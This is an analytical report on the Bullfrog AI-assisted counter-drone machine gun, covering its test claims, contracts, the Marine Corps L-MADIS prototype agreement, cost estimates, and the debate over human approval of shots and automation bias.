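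ACS reported that the gun shot down drones "day after day", sometimes several in quick succession. It did not give the number of drones, shots or misses, or the distances. It also called Bullfrog the only counter-drone system in the Defense Department that could detect, track, identify and defeat a target autonomously. The Phalanx had long done the same against missiles, so the claim depends on a narrow definition of a counter-drone system. More than 30 officials and members of Congress attended ACS's demonstrations. ACS listed the Marine Corps among the organisations present, almost two years before the Marines chose the gun.

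### Seven drones at Fort Irwin

Allen Control Systems published more detail about Project Convergence Capstone 5, an Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 26 February to 16 March 2025. The company reported that Bullfrog killed all seven drones that came within range during a breach, an exercise in which troops force a way through obstacles. An Army captain, Allison Carlisle, adjudicated each kill.

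"Adjudicated" could mean that she confirmed the wreckage of real drones, but umpires at military exercises also use the word for rulings on simulated shots. ACS did not say whether the gun fired live rounds. A simulated engagement would test how well the software finds drones, aims and moves to the next target, but not the recoil, the spread of the bullets or the damage they do.

Seven drones are also a small sample. If each attempt is independent, a gun that kills 90 per cent of drones has a 48 per cent chance of killing all seven, and one that kills 65 per cent has a 5 per cent chance. The result makes a kill rate far below two-thirds unlikely, but it can't reliably distinguish a good gun from an excellent one. ACS counted only drones within range, and it did not report how many others took part, how fast the seven flew or how long the gun took to kill them.

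Seven drones flying straight at the gun at 20 metres per second would cover the last 800 metres in 40 seconds. The crew would have less than six seconds for each one, including the operator's decision, the burst and the bullets' flight. ACS acknowledged that the exercise had produced lessons for improving Bullfrog's efficiency in switching targets, its durability and its performance in low light. The low-light lessons support the doubts about how well a camera-based system works after dark.

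ACS reported better results for Bullfrog's ease of use. It said that more than 40 soldiers from several specialities had each qualified on the weapon in under 30 minutes, and that a crew could get it out of storage and ready in less than two minutes. The short training time is plausible for a weapon that aims itself, but ACS did not describe what a soldier had to do to qualify.

### Yuma and a jammed gun

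In April 2025 the Joint Counter-small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Office (JCO), which then coordinated the Pentagon's work on defence against small drones, held its sixth industry demonstration at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Defense and Munitions reported that ACS had announced beforehand that the JCO had selected Bullfrog to take part.

*C-sUAS demo innovates at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025) describes three weeks of tests against drones at short range. Engineers used intelligence surveys to reproduce the radio conditions of current conflicts. The office wanted systems that a soldier could wear or carry for use against Group 1 and 2 drones, and systems that could stop larger Group 3 drones. Bullfrog is far too heavy to carry, so it probably faced the Group 3 targets. These are easier to see and hit than a quadcopter, but a 7.62 mm bullet is less likely to bring one down.

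Major Matthew Mellor, who ran the demonstrations, said the office would ask the best performers for prototype proposals and then buy a few of their systems. Schauer's account includes no results for individual companies. ACS won an Army contract that autumn, but from a different organisation, the Army Applications Laboratory, so the contract is not evidence that Bullfrog did well at Yuma.

In late summer 2025 ACS mounted Bullfrog on a pickup truck at a ranch in Austin and fired at drones in front of Army and intelligence officials and investors. Jeans, the reporter who gave the most informative account of the gun in action, wrote that one drone fell in flames after a short burst. The gun later jammed, and the remaining drones flew towards it and away again, undamaged.

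Any belt-fed machine gun can jam, and the gunner usually pulls back the charging handle, clears the round and fires again. On a remote mount, someone has to leave cover to do this unless a motor can work the handle. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 400 metres in 20 seconds, so even a quick repair could come too late. Simoni dismissed the problem and told Jeans that the product, then in its "post-adolescent stage", would be ready by the end of the year. One jam at one demonstration is too little evidence to estimate how often Bullfrog jams. The Army would need to count stoppages over thousands of rounds, in dust and rain as well as on a dry range.

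### Later Army trials

ACS also carried out an "operational assessment" of a later version, Bullfrog v2.5, for the Army, according to the caption of an Army photograph that Roaten published in July 2026. The caption is the only public record of the assessment, and it gives no location, date, targets or results. In American weapons testing, an operational assessment usually examines how well a system would work for ordinary troops in realistic conditions. But the caption also describes the event as a demonstration, and ACS conducted it rather than soldiers, so the test may have been less demanding than the term implies.

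Companies and universities competed in an unmanned systems contest at a proving ground in Bryan, Texas, from 27 to 29 October 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechOverwatch competition showcases autonomous capabilities* (2025). Allen Control Systems (2026) announced the following February that Bullfrog was among the winners, with a $2 million development award. The company said the judges had considered real-world performance, technical innovation and the potential for wider use, so the win does not show how many drones Bullfrog hit.

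In the same month as the contest, ACS announced that the Army had begun evaluating Bullfrog on Abrams tanks and Bradley infantry fighting vehicles. OODA Loop reported that the mounts were dummies that could not fire. Engineers can use a dummy to check whether the mount fits and whether it obstructs a hatch or the main gun, but not to test accuracy.

Bullfrog next appeared at an Army event called Operation Jailbreak. There, six companies combined their products into a pair of unmanned vehicles in less than a week and demonstrated them to the Secretary of the Army, according to Defence Blog's *Six companies built an autonomous hunter-killer robot in under a week* (2026). A Leonardo DRS radar on one vehicle passed targets to the Bullfrog on the other. L-MADIS also divides its equipment between two vehicles and already has a radar, so this arrangement is a useful precedent for the Marines. Defence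 Blog described the pair as able to engage drones with no human in the targeting loop, but did not report that the gun fired at any. It also noted that the event was not meant to test reliability or cybersecurity.

### The first customers

In March 2025, before ACS had announced any sales, Simoni told Mathews that the company expected $50 million in revenue that year from two US government contracts and sales abroad. That would be roughly 140 mounts at the later price of about $350,000 each, if all the money came from hardware. Most of the deals ACS later announced have no published value, so they don't show whether it met the forecast.

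The first contract was with US Special Operations Command, in September 2025. It covers Bullfrogs for boats and other vehicles used by maritime special operators. ManTech, an established defence contractor, manages the work. Neither the value nor the number of mounts is public, according to Defense One's *SOCOM to get robotic anti-drone turret for maritime platforms*. The gun relies on precise aim, which is harder on a boat because the deck rolls and pitches and salt spray can cover the cameras.

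The Army followed in October with a contract worth $1.5 million. Allen Control Systems said its partners were the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center and a brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division that tries out new equipment. The contract starts with a study of five widely used combat vehicles, and the Army then chooses at least two to fit with the M240 version. Mike Wior, the chief executive, told Roaten that soldiers of the division were due to test it with live fire in October 2026. Options for further vehicles could add as much as $4.5 million. At the price Jeans reported, $1.5 million would buy only about four mounts, so this was a contract for engineering and testing, far from a decision to equip the Army.

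On 5 November 2025 ACS announced orders from the armed forces of South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The orders include training, technical help and maintenance, but Sengupta said the number of mounts was undisclosed. Romania signed a memorandum of understanding to produce Bullfrog locally, according to Army Recognition's *U.S.'s Bullfrog Counter-UAS system wins South Korea-UAE orders*. Such a memorandum normally records an intention without committing the government to buy anything.

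In early 2026 ACS said it would triple its premises in Austin to more than 57,000 square feet. The extra space was for testing and for "low rate initial production", the Pentagon's term for the small batches made before full production.

### "Deployed" and "validated"

When Allen Control Systems (ACS) announced the Marines' choice in July 2026, it described Bullfrog as "already deployed with the U.S. Army and Navy". The release gives no unit, place, date or number of guns. "Deployed" can mean that troops have taken a weapon on operations, but companies also use the word for equipment that a unit has only received. The Army claim could refer to the trials and the vehicle contract. The Navy claim may refer to the special operations boats, because Navy sailors crew most such craft, though Defense One did not identify the unit. No public account of these contracts and trials describes Bullfrog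 shooting down a drone in combat.

In the same sentence, the release calls the gun "validated through Joint Interagency Task Force 401". JIATF 401 is the Pentagon body that coordinates counter-drone policy and buying. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set it up in August 2025 to replace the JCO, the office that had run the Yuma demonstrations, so the task force may have inherited the data from Bullfrog's test there.

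JIATF 401 also runs an online marketplace, which opened in February 2026 with a dozen counter-drone systems. Buyers can use it to compare performance data and "real-world test results", according to Air University, and the task force planned to add products when companies asked for them. The Pentagon calls the marketplace's products "validated capabilities", as quoted in NCMBC's *Department of War Enhances C-UAS Marketplace to Expand Access to Validated Technologies*. Scher (2026) reported in *JIATF-401 Drone Defense Marketplace broadens allied access to counter-drone capabilities* that the task force opened the marketplace to allies in May.

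ACS may therefore have meant that JIATF 401 had reviewed Bullfrog's test data, or only that the marketplace listed the gun. It may also have used "validated" in a weaker sense, to mean that customers had paid for the gun. *Allen Control Systems to expand to meet demand for Bullfrog C-UAS*, published by Unmanned Airspace, cites an earlier company announcement that described Bullfrog as "validated by contracts" from the Army, Special Operations Command and allied militaries. The July release fits this reading because it names "allied military customers" alongside the task force. Without a published test report, the phrase is evidence of official interest but not clear evidence of how often the gun hits.

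### Missed drones and false alarms

ACS's claim to miss fewer than 2 per cent of drones refers to how often the software fails to detect them, not how often the gun hits them. Army Recognition reported the figure as a false-negative rate, which covers only drones that are present but go undetected. Flaherty, in *Shooting UAVs*, described it as a "detection error of under 2%", which could also include false alarms.

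Detection is only the first of several steps that must all succeed:

chance of a kill = chance of detection × chance that the operator approves in time × chance that the burst hits × chance that the hit brings the drone down

ACS has not published figures for the last three chances. If they were, for example, 95, 60 and 90 per cent, a gun with 98 per cent detection would stop about half of the drones.

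The false-negative rate also has a counterpart, and a buyer needs both:

- false-negative rate = drones missed ÷ drones present
- false-positive rate = other objects labelled as drones ÷ other objects present

If 10 drones and 1,000 birds pass the cameras in a day, a detector with a false-negative rate of 2 per cent finds 9.8 of the drones on average. If its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, it also reports 10 birds as drones, and about half of its alerts are wrong. At 5 per cent, it reports 50 birds, and about five in six alerts are wrong. Engineers can trade one error for the other by changing the confidence score required for an alert. Each false alert takes an operator's attention for a few seconds, and a crew that sees mostly birds may start to ignore the screen.

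Army Recognition does not specify whether ACS counted errors per image or per drone, which also matters. At 30 images a second, a detector that misses a drone in one image will usually find it in the next, so a 2 per cent miss rate per image would do little harm. If the rate applies to whole flights, one drone in 50 gets through undetected. False alarms, however, add up as the camera takes more images. At 108,000 images an hour, a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 images would produce about 11 an hour.

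### The $10 kill

In the announcement about Camp Atterbury, ACS wrote that Bullfrog's cost per kill was "expected to be around $10", but did not explain how it had arrived at this forecast. In 2026 Eric B wrote that the gun "costs ten dollars per engagement", and Khomenko's headline applied the $10 to the turret itself. After Fort Irwin, ACS claimed to have cut the cost to the price of a single bullet, although the gun fires in bursts.

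The $10 figure can cover only ammunition. ACS did not give a price per round, so the table shows what $10 would buy at three assumed prices, with the gun firing 850 rounds a minute.

| Assumed price per round | Rounds for $10 | Firing time |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 20 | 1.4 seconds |
| $1 | 10 | 0.7 seconds |
| $2 | 5 | 0.35 seconds |

In Austin, a burst of about six rounds brought down a drone. At $1.67 a round, that burst would cost $10, so the claim is believable for a drone that falls to the first burst or two. It is wrong if the gun typically needs five or six bursts. The average cost should also include the rounds fired at drones that escape.

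It also leaves out much larger costs. Jeff Fluhr of Craft Ventures told Mathews that "the only variable cost is the bullet each time", but the buyer must first pay about $350,000 for the mount. Over 100 kills, that adds $3,500 per kill. Simoni told Defense One that small attack drones cost between $1,000 and $10,000. Counting only the mount and $10 of ammunition per kill, a Bullfrog would have to shoot down about 350 of the cheapest drones, or 35 of the most expensive, before its average cost per kill fell below the price of the drone. The gun, spare barrels, vehicle, crew, practice ammunition and repairs would raise those numbers, as would a radar if the gun needs one to find targets.

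The $10 figure is still useful to a crew that already has the gun and is choosing between it and a missile, because the mount is paid for either way, but it is misleading for a buyer. Even at $3,510 a kill, though, Bullfrog would be far cheaper than the interceptors American forces fired at Shaheds in 2026, provided the target came within the gun's much shorter range.

### Published tests of rival guns

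No government report of Bullfrog's hits, misses and rounds fired appears to be public. The Army has published somewhat more about a gun system of its own, Ballistic Low Altitude Drone Engagement (BLADE), which adds drone-tracking equipment to the Army's standard remote weapon station. On 1 August 2025, soldiers of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment used it from a Stryker armoured vehicle in Poland and shot down several drones 500 to 800 metres away, according to the U.S. Army's *BLADE cuts down drones at Project Flytrap 4.0*. Some of the drones flew at the same time, and the system moved from one to the next within seconds.

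This account also comes from the developer, so it is not independent evidence. But it gives the distances of the kills, which ACS did not give for Camp Atterbury or Fort Irwin, and regular soldiers operated the gun. The longest distance matches the maximum effective range that ACS claims for the M240 version of Bullfrog.

In April 2026, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, the Army tested another system, fire-control software for the same standard weapon station. It shot down drones while the vehicle was moving, according to *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (Barth, 2026). If the software works well enough, the Army could upgrade mounts it already owns instead of buying new ones. That option is less useful for the Marines' light buggies, which had no such mount.

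In June 2024, two months before Bullfrog's debut at Camp Atterbury, the Pentagon's JCO tested machine guns, rockets, jammers, interceptor drones and microwave weapons against a mass drone attack. An official said afterwards that no single capability could defeat the attack and that defenders needed several layers of defence, according to the U.S. Army transcript *Media Roundtable on JCO Industry Day Demo #5*. An L-MADIS with both a jammer and a gun would follow that advice on a small scale.

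The office had also tested five cheap systems at Yuma in 2021. They included a stabilised gun by Flex Force, a 30 mm round by Northrop Grumman that bursts near its target, and Smart Shooter's Smash Hopper, a light remote weapon station. Roque reported in *US DoD tests out five 'cheap' counter-drone systems* that the three kinetic systems had varying success. Staff at the test counted the rounds fired in each engagement and recorded any damage to the drones, according to Defense Daily. The same data for Bullfrog, with the price of a round, would be enough to check the $10 claim.

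## The selection of July 2026 and what followed

Allen Control Systems (ACS), Bullfrog's manufacturer, announced on 20 July 2026 that the Marine Corps had selected the gun under its GBAD programme. The Marines would integrate it into L-MADIS through a prototype Other Transaction Agreement (OTA), a flexible type of contract. ACS said the gun was meant to counter cheap armed drones, although critics object that it can also target people. The company did not give a price, number of guns, delivery date or version of Bullfrog.

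ACS put the agreement's initial value at roughly $6.2 million, according to Breaking Defense. Roaten, in Janes, called the amount undisclosed and said ACS had not answered Janes' questions before publication. Neither report quotes a Marine Corps official, nor does Sampson, and no Marine Corps statement on the choice appears to be public. ACS would gain little by inventing a deal with a named programme of its own customer, so there is little reason to doubt that the agreement exists. Its size and terms are less certain because ACS is the only source for them.

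| Question | Published answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Value | about $6.2 million initially | ACS, in Breaking Defense |
| Gun | M240 | Breaking Defense; unclear according to Roaten |
| Vehicle | Polaris MRZR, or Ultra-Light Tactical Vehicle | Breaking Defense; Roaten |
| Number of Bullfrogs | none | – |
| Delivery and test dates | none | – |
| Competing companies | none | – |

The gun is very probably the M240. Sampson noticed that ACS's announcement linked to its web page for the M240 version, which was the only version in service in December 2025. ACS claims this version can attack drones of up to 1,320 lb, the upper weight limit of Group 3, but a rifle-calibre bullet may pass through the wings or body of a drone that large without bringing it down.

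The two reports on the vehicle are compatible, because the Ultra-Light Tactical Vehicle (ULTV) is a later version of the MRZR. Marine Corps Systems Command said in autumn 2025 that L-MADIS uses the ULTV, so the Marines will probably mount the gun on that model.

### How a prototype agreement works

The Pentagon makes most of its purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has detailed rules on competition, accounting and intellectual property. For prototypes, section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code lets it set most of those rules aside. The military and the company negotiate their own terms, and the military often pays in instalments as the company completes each stage.

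Congress wanted to attract companies that avoid defence work because of the paperwork. A prototype OTA therefore usually needs a significant contribution from a "nontraditional" contractor, roughly one that has not recently held a large defence contract subject to the government's full cost accounting rules. Without such a contractor or a group of small businesses, the companies usually have to pay at least a third of the cost. ACS, which has relied on venture capital and had few sales before 2025, probably counts as nontraditional.

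If the prototype works, the military can give the same company a production contract without holding a new competition. The law sets two main conditions:

- the military used a competition to choose the company for the prototype
- the company has successfully completed the prototype project

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which rules on disputes over federal contracts, upheld Oracle's complaint about a production deal of this kind. The Army had awarded cloud-computing work to REAN Cloud after a prototype project. The office found that the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and that REAN Cloud had not finished the prototype.

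Outsiders can't yet tell whether the Marines could use this shortcut for Bullfrog, because neither ACS nor the Marine Corps has said publicly whether other companies competed. If none did, the Marines would need to hold a competition before production or find another legal basis for buying from ACS alone.

Public records of other prototype agreements include such details. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract data, lists the Marines' January 2026 agreement with MAK Technologies for equipment to train amphibious vehicle gunners. According to the entry, the Marines held a competition and had committed $3.7 million of a possible $7.8 million. The work was due to end after six months but could continue for a year. No similar entry for Bullfrog appears to be public.

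### From selection to fielding

In July 2026 the Marines chose Bullfrog for a prototype project. To field it widely, they would still have to fit it to the buggies, test it, find money for production, sign a second contract and train the crews. The turret for the larger MADIS took about four and a half years to go from the Marines' request for Kongsberg's final proposal in June 2020 to the first unit in December 2024. Bullfrog could move faster because ACS was already building it, but the MADIS timeline shows how long integration can take even with mature components.

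The Marines have published no purchase quantities or delivery dates for Bullfrog, but they have for DASH, another light counter-drone system. In a notice quoted in TWZ's *Company Behind Drone-Killing Hellfire Missile-Armed Buggy Set To Get Marine Corps Contract*, they said they intended to buy up to 50 systems. They expected two by 30 May 2026 and the other 48 by December, so that DASH could enter service in fiscal year 2027. The notice also covered training, spare parts and repairs.

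### What $6.2 million could buy

Jeans reported a price of about $350,000 per Bullfrog, so $6.2 million would buy 17 if the Marines spent all of it on hardware. That is nearly enough for one gun for each of the 21 pairs of L-MADIS buggies they plan. But a prototype project also has to pay for engineering, software, spare parts and tests, so the number is probably much lower.

"Initial value" suggests that the agreement could grow, as the one with MAK Technologies could. It is unclear whether the Marines have committed the whole $6.2 million or whether some of it depends on later stages. The amount committed can be far below a contract's maximum value. According to Federal Compass' *Marine Corps Award*, the Marines had committed only $28.2 million, or 14 per cent, of the $200 million ceiling on Anduril's contract to supply a weapon for MADIS.

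The Marine Corps requested approximately $1.27 billion for GBAD in fiscal year 2027, Breaking Defense reported. The Bullfrog agreement equals about 0.5 per cent of that sum. This comparison is only rough, because the request covers the whole programme, including MADIS, and Congress decides how much of it to grant. The Marines also signed the agreement before fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, so the first payments probably came from an earlier budget.

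The price of a set is a more useful comparison for a production decision. The Marines' 2024 budget request listed an L-MADIS at $4.6 million, and one Bullfrog would add about 8 per cent to that. Equipping all 21 pairs with one gun each would cost about $7.4 million for the mounts alone. That would be a small part of GBAD's budget, so the test results and the work of fitting the gun are likely to matter more than its price.

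### Three hundred pounds on a buggy

Each buggy also has to carry its crew and electronics. Polaris rates the older four-seat diesel MRZR for about 1,500 lb in total, including the people in it. Belted 7.62 mm ammunition weighs roughly 65 lb per 1,000 rounds. If two Marines with armour, weapons and packs weigh 250 lb each, the load looks like this:

| Load | Weight |
|---|---|
| Bullfrog without ammunition | 300 lb |
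| 1,000 rounds | 65 lb |
| Two Marines with equipment | 500 lb |
| Left for everything else | 635 lb |
| Total | 1,500 lb |

The remaining 635 lb would have to cover the jammer, radios, computers, batteries, water and spare parts. A radar at the Marines' 500 lb limit would leave only 135 lb for everything else. The crew would therefore have good reason to put the gun and the radar on different buggies, although neither ACS nor the Marine Corps has said which buggy will carry Bullfrog. The ULTV is newer and may carry more. Marine Corps Systems Command was prepared to put a radar of up to 500 lb on the ULTV's roll cage, the frame that protects the crew if the vehicle turns over.

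NDIA's figures show that the Army's standard remote weapon station is only slightly heavier than Bullfrog. But the Army usually mounts it on vehicles that weigh several tonnes, while an empty diesel MRZR weighs about one tonne.

A heavy gun high on the roll cage also makes a narrow buggy more likely to tip over on a slope or in a fast turn. A light vehicle rocks more on its suspension when the gun fires. A tilt of a tenth of a degree would move the point of aim by 1.4 metres at 800 metres, so Bullfrog's motors would have to correct for the movement while the gun fires about 14 rounds a second. Army tests on tanks and other heavy vehicles can't show how well the motors would do this on a buggy.

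The Marines also need to load the buggies into V-22s and helicopters. A gun on top makes the vehicle taller, so the crew may have to remove it before a flight and remount it after landing. ACS said after Fort Irwin that a crew could get Bullfrog out of storage and ready in under two minutes. If Marines could do the same on a landing zone, the delay would be short, but they couldn't use the gun until they had finished.

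### Connecting the gun to changing sensors

The crew will get the most from Bullfrog if the radar can direct it towards a drone before Bullfrog's own cameras find it. L-MADIS's existing sensor can detect a drone up to 3,000 metres away. From that distance, a quadcopter flying at 20 metres per second would take almost two minutes to come within the gun's range. The crew could use that time to identify the drone and try the jammer, with the gun already pointing towards it.

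To do this, engineers have to link Bullfrog's software to the Marines' command software, which collects the radar's tracks. They also have to stop the gun from firing in directions where it could hit its own vehicle, the jammer's antennas or the other buggy. In its request for a new radar, Marine Corps Systems Command assigned the specialised integration work to a government team instead of the radar's manufacturer. The Marines may divide the work on Bullfrog the same way, in which case ACS would not control the whole schedule.

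The other sensors may change during the project. In May 2026, two months before the Bullfrog announcement, the Marines asked companies about new cameras for both MADIS and L-MADIS. The request, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS) and Light-MADIS Optics* (2026), called for daylight and infrared cameras that could detect and track drones from Groups 1 to 3 day and night, whether the vehicle was moving or parked. The Marines also wanted the cameras to turn automatically toward targets detected by another sensor, and asked whether a laser rangefinder was available.

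Such a camera could help Bullfrog after dark and give it the distance to a target. But the request was only a market survey, and the Marines did not promise to buy anything. If they replace the radar or the cameras after connecting Bullfrog to the existing ones, they will have to repeat some of the work and testing.

### The first delivery to Hawaii

Two months after the announcement, the Marines delivered L-MADIS to the 1st LAAD Battalion in Hawaii for the first time. Training began in August and ended with the delivery in the week of 14 September, according to Seapower. The trainees started in a classroom, then operated the system in the field. Major Ryan Aukerman, who leads the L-MADIS team in the programme office, said instructors collected written comments from the trainees and reviewed the course with them at the end.

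According to the official description published by Seapower, L-MADIS detects, tracks and identifies aircraft on the move and stops them by "Radio Frequency-defeat", meaning with its jammer. This strongly suggests that the battalion received the system without Bullfrog, as one would expect so soon after a prototype agreement. It also suggests that L-MADIS previously had no gun of its own. Adcock reported that the battalion had received two MADIS in December 2025, so it did have guns on its heavier vehicles.

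The Marines expect to finish fielding L-MADIS in 2028. Unless Bullfrog is ready well before then, the Marines will have to add it to buggies that units already use. Those units would lose their systems for a time, and gunners trained only on jamming would have to learn when to stop jamming and shoot, how to clear a stoppage in the gun, and where missed bullets might land.

### ACS's factories and forecasts

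Allen Control Systems (ACS) was preparing to build far more guns than the Marines could need for L-MADIS. In June 2026 it announced a $200 million funding round and said the money would go towards manufacturing, faster deployment and new products. In August Mike Wior, then chief executive, said ACS was making 10 units a week and was about to announce large plants in Texas and Alabama that could raise output to thousands a month, according to *How Silicon Valley just might save America from the growing drone threat* (Roberts, 2026).

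At 10 a week, ACS could build one Bullfrog for each of the 21 planned L-MADIS pairs in just over two weeks, so the pace of the Marines' project depends much more on integration, testing and contracts than on how fast ACS can build the guns.

Wior also told Roberts that revenue had been around $10 million in 2025 and would reach the "low nine figures", meaning somewhat over $100 million, in 2026. A full year at 10 units a week and $350,000 each would bring in $182 million, so the forecast is possible if ACS finds buyers for everything it makes. There is reason for caution, because in March 2025 Steven Simoni predicted $50 million for that year, about five times what the company took in. Roberts advised investors to be sceptical of the claims of all such companies.

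Roberts wrote that Bullfrogs were "already making a difference" in the Middle East, where Iranian drones had killed American troops. This is the closest any account comes to reporting combat use. But Roberts did not name a unit or specific location, or describe the gun shooting down a drone, and the article relied heavily on Wior.

ACS expanded in Texas and California in September, according to the headline of Axios' *Bullfrog-maker ACS expanding in Texas, California*. It opened an engineering office in Mountain View that month, according to Simplify's *Allen Control Systems*, a company profile on a jobs website. The profile also reproduces an October report from Built In that described a 191,000-square-foot site in Austin, more than three times the space ACS had announced in February.

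### Partnerships, tests and a new chief executive

In October ACS agreed to work with Echodyne, an American radar manufacturer, to connect Echodyne's EchoShield radar to Bullfrog. EchoShield measures a drone's position and speed and would send them directly to the gun's software. The companies planned more tests together but gave no sales figures or delivery schedule. Later that month ACS formed a similar partnership with CX2, which makes jammers and sensors that locate radio signals. Simoni said the companies would demonstrate jammers, rockets and guns together on unmanned ground vehicles over the next several months. This work would give ACS experience with the combination of radar, jammer and gun that the Marines want on L-MADIS, but the companies do not mention the Marine project in either announcement as reproduced by Simplify.

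When Allen Control Systems (ACS) claimed in July that JIATF 401 had "validated" the gun, it was probably referring at least partly to sales. ACS had already mentioned contracts through the task force in June. According to the October reports, it had also received an award from the task force for a project called Domestic Shield, and Bullfrog was on the task force's online marketplace.

In June ACS had also claimed a "100 percent success rate" for Bullfrog at T-REX 26-1, a later round of the Pentagon trials where the gun made its debut in 2024. ACS did not say how many drones were involved or what counted as success, so the claim is hard to assess. Unmanned Airspace illustrated its report on the Echodyne agreement with a photograph of Bullfrog at tests in September 2026, but the caption does not include the location or the customer.

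On 10 November, Built In reported that ACS had set up a division to develop high-energy lasers, led by two former members of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command. A laser needs no ammunition, and its beam arrives almost instantly, so the operator would not have to aim ahead of the drone. However, the beam must stay on one spot long enough to burn through. Built In also quoted Joe Bingold as ACS's president and chief executive. Wior still led the company in mid-October, so ACS changed its leader less than four months after winning the Marine agreement.

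By early December 2026, neither ACS nor the Marine Corps appeared to have announced a test of Bullfrog on an L-MADIS buggy, a delivery to a Marine unit or a production order. The Army had planned its own live-fire test of the gun for October, but no results appeared to be public.

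## The objection that the gun can target people

Within days of the July 2026 announcement, technology journalists objected that Bullfrog, which Allen Control Systems (ACS) markets as a defence against drones, could also target people. TechSpot pointed to footage ACS published in which Bullfrog switches from objects in the air to targets on the ground. TechSpot also argued that an operator who only approves the shot has little real control over it.

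ACS responded in a statement to The Register, a British technology news site, which suggests that The Register had raised the same concern. TechSpot then added the statement to its article.

The footage is limited evidence. TechSpot describes it in one sentence and does not specify whether the ground targets were people, vehicles or dummies, whether an operator chose them, or whether the gun fired. The video Sampson described shows Bullfrog firing at a drone.

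Most of the other criticism also came from journalists. In Taiwan, TechNews' *美軍陸戰隊引進「牛蛙」AI 武器站，反無人機系統背後隱含自動殺傷風險* (2026) warned in its headline of a hidden risk of automated killing. Tangermann asked "What could go wrong?" after the first trial in 2024. OECD's *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI harms, classes Bullfrog as an "AI incident", partly because the gun jammed at the Austin demonstration. Nobody was hurt there, and the same page classes one news report about the gun as only a "hazard", so the label means little.

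No human rights group, member of Congress or independent weapons expert appears to have commented publicly on Bullfrog's ability to target people, though several were campaigning on military AI more broadly. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for a moratorium until governments ensure, among other things, that military AI stays "within the cognitive capacities of users". Three days before the Bullfrog announcement, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported on a bill that would require human oversight of lethal AI weapons. These proposals are relevant to Bullfrog but are not evidence of what it can do.

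### What ACS conceded and what it denied

ACS told The Register that Bullfrog can identify and target people, according to TechSpot's paraphrase. This is better evidence than the footage because it comes from the manufacturer and is clearly about people. ACS denied only that the gun could engage people without human oversight. A representative said the gun had "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets", including "human combatants".

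This denial is narrower than it appears. If the gun chose a person and opened fire while an operator watched, the Pentagon would class it as operator-supervised, so protections against "fully autonomous engagement" might not prevent this. "Human oversight" can also mean either approving each shot or only watching.

The phrase "designated targets" is also ambiguous, because either the operator or the software could designate them. ACS mentioned "human combatants" but did not claim that the software can tell a combatant from a civilian.

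ACS added that it had designed the system to comply with accepted rules of engagement and the laws of war. Commanders write rules of engagement for each operation, and may forbid in one what they allow in another. A manufacturer can't guarantee that troops will use a gun lawfully, even if it designs the gun so that they can.

### From tracking a person to firing

ACS has confirmed that Bullfrog can track people. They should be easier to aim at than drones, because they move more slowly and can't suddenly climb or dive. While a bullet travels 800 metres, someone walking across the line of fire at 1.5 metres per second covers about 2.5 metres, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 33. People may be harder to detect, however, because they stand among trees, walls and vehicles instead of against the sky, and they can take cover.

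Nothing about the gun prevents it from firing at people. The M240 is an infantry machine gun, and ACS has not described any device that stops it from firing at particular kinds of target. The company also has not always presented Bullfrog solely as a counter-drone weapon. When ACS won its contract for special operations boats in 2025, C-UAS Hub's *ACS wins US contract for AI weapon system* reported that the gun could engage "a wide range of targets".

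According to most published descriptions, a human must approve each engagement, but these rely largely on information from ACS, and no government test report confirms them.

Whether a software change could remove the approval step depends on how the operator's button is connected to the gun. There are two basic designs:

- The button closes an electrical circuit that the firing mechanism needs. No change to the software could then fire the gun without a press.
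- The button sends a message to a computer, which works the trigger. New software could then fire without waiting for the message.

ACS has not published the design. Its phrase "software protections" suggests the second arrangement, or at least does not mention a physical barrier. If so, an update could remove the approval step without any visible change to the gun. The Marines could check by examining the wiring and finding out who can install new software and how the gun verifies that an update is genuine.

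### What a button press is worth

TechSpot accepted that a person authorises each shot, but argued that "the final button press means little" when AI selects, tracks and recommends the target. The operator of an ordinary remote weapon station studies the target before firing, whereas a Bullfrog operator can be given a target that the software has found and classified. The operator can still refuse to fire, so the value of requiring approval depends on how often operators reject the software's mistakes.

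Psychologists call this problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3 per cent. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments, which they had been told were reliable, showed that it was wrong.

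If the software presented 10 drones and 10 birds as targets, a Bullfrog operator who made the second kind of mistake at that rate would fire at six or seven of the birds. An operator who caught nine in ten of the software's mistakes would fire at one. These numbers only illustrate the possible range, because students reading gauges are a poor stand-in for trained Marines looking at video.

In the experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), participants received almost identical recommendations, some of them from an algorithm, and adjusted the algorithm's less often. But their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate, so more intervention would not have helped. Letting people adjust the recommendations also made them 7 percentage points more likely to prefer an algorithm, and more confident in their predictions. An approval button could likewise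 increase trust in Bullfrog without improving the decisions. This task was not military either, so it did not test decisions about whether to shoot.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little more relied on it too heavily, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This matters for Bullfrog because ACS claims that soldiers qualified on it in under 30 minutes, which may be enough to learn the controls but leaves little time to learn how the software fails.

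In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked for attack, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to verify targets independently. Lavender used intelligence data, not a camera on a gun, but if the officers' account is accurate, people can approve attacks almost automatically even when no missile or drone is about to hit them.

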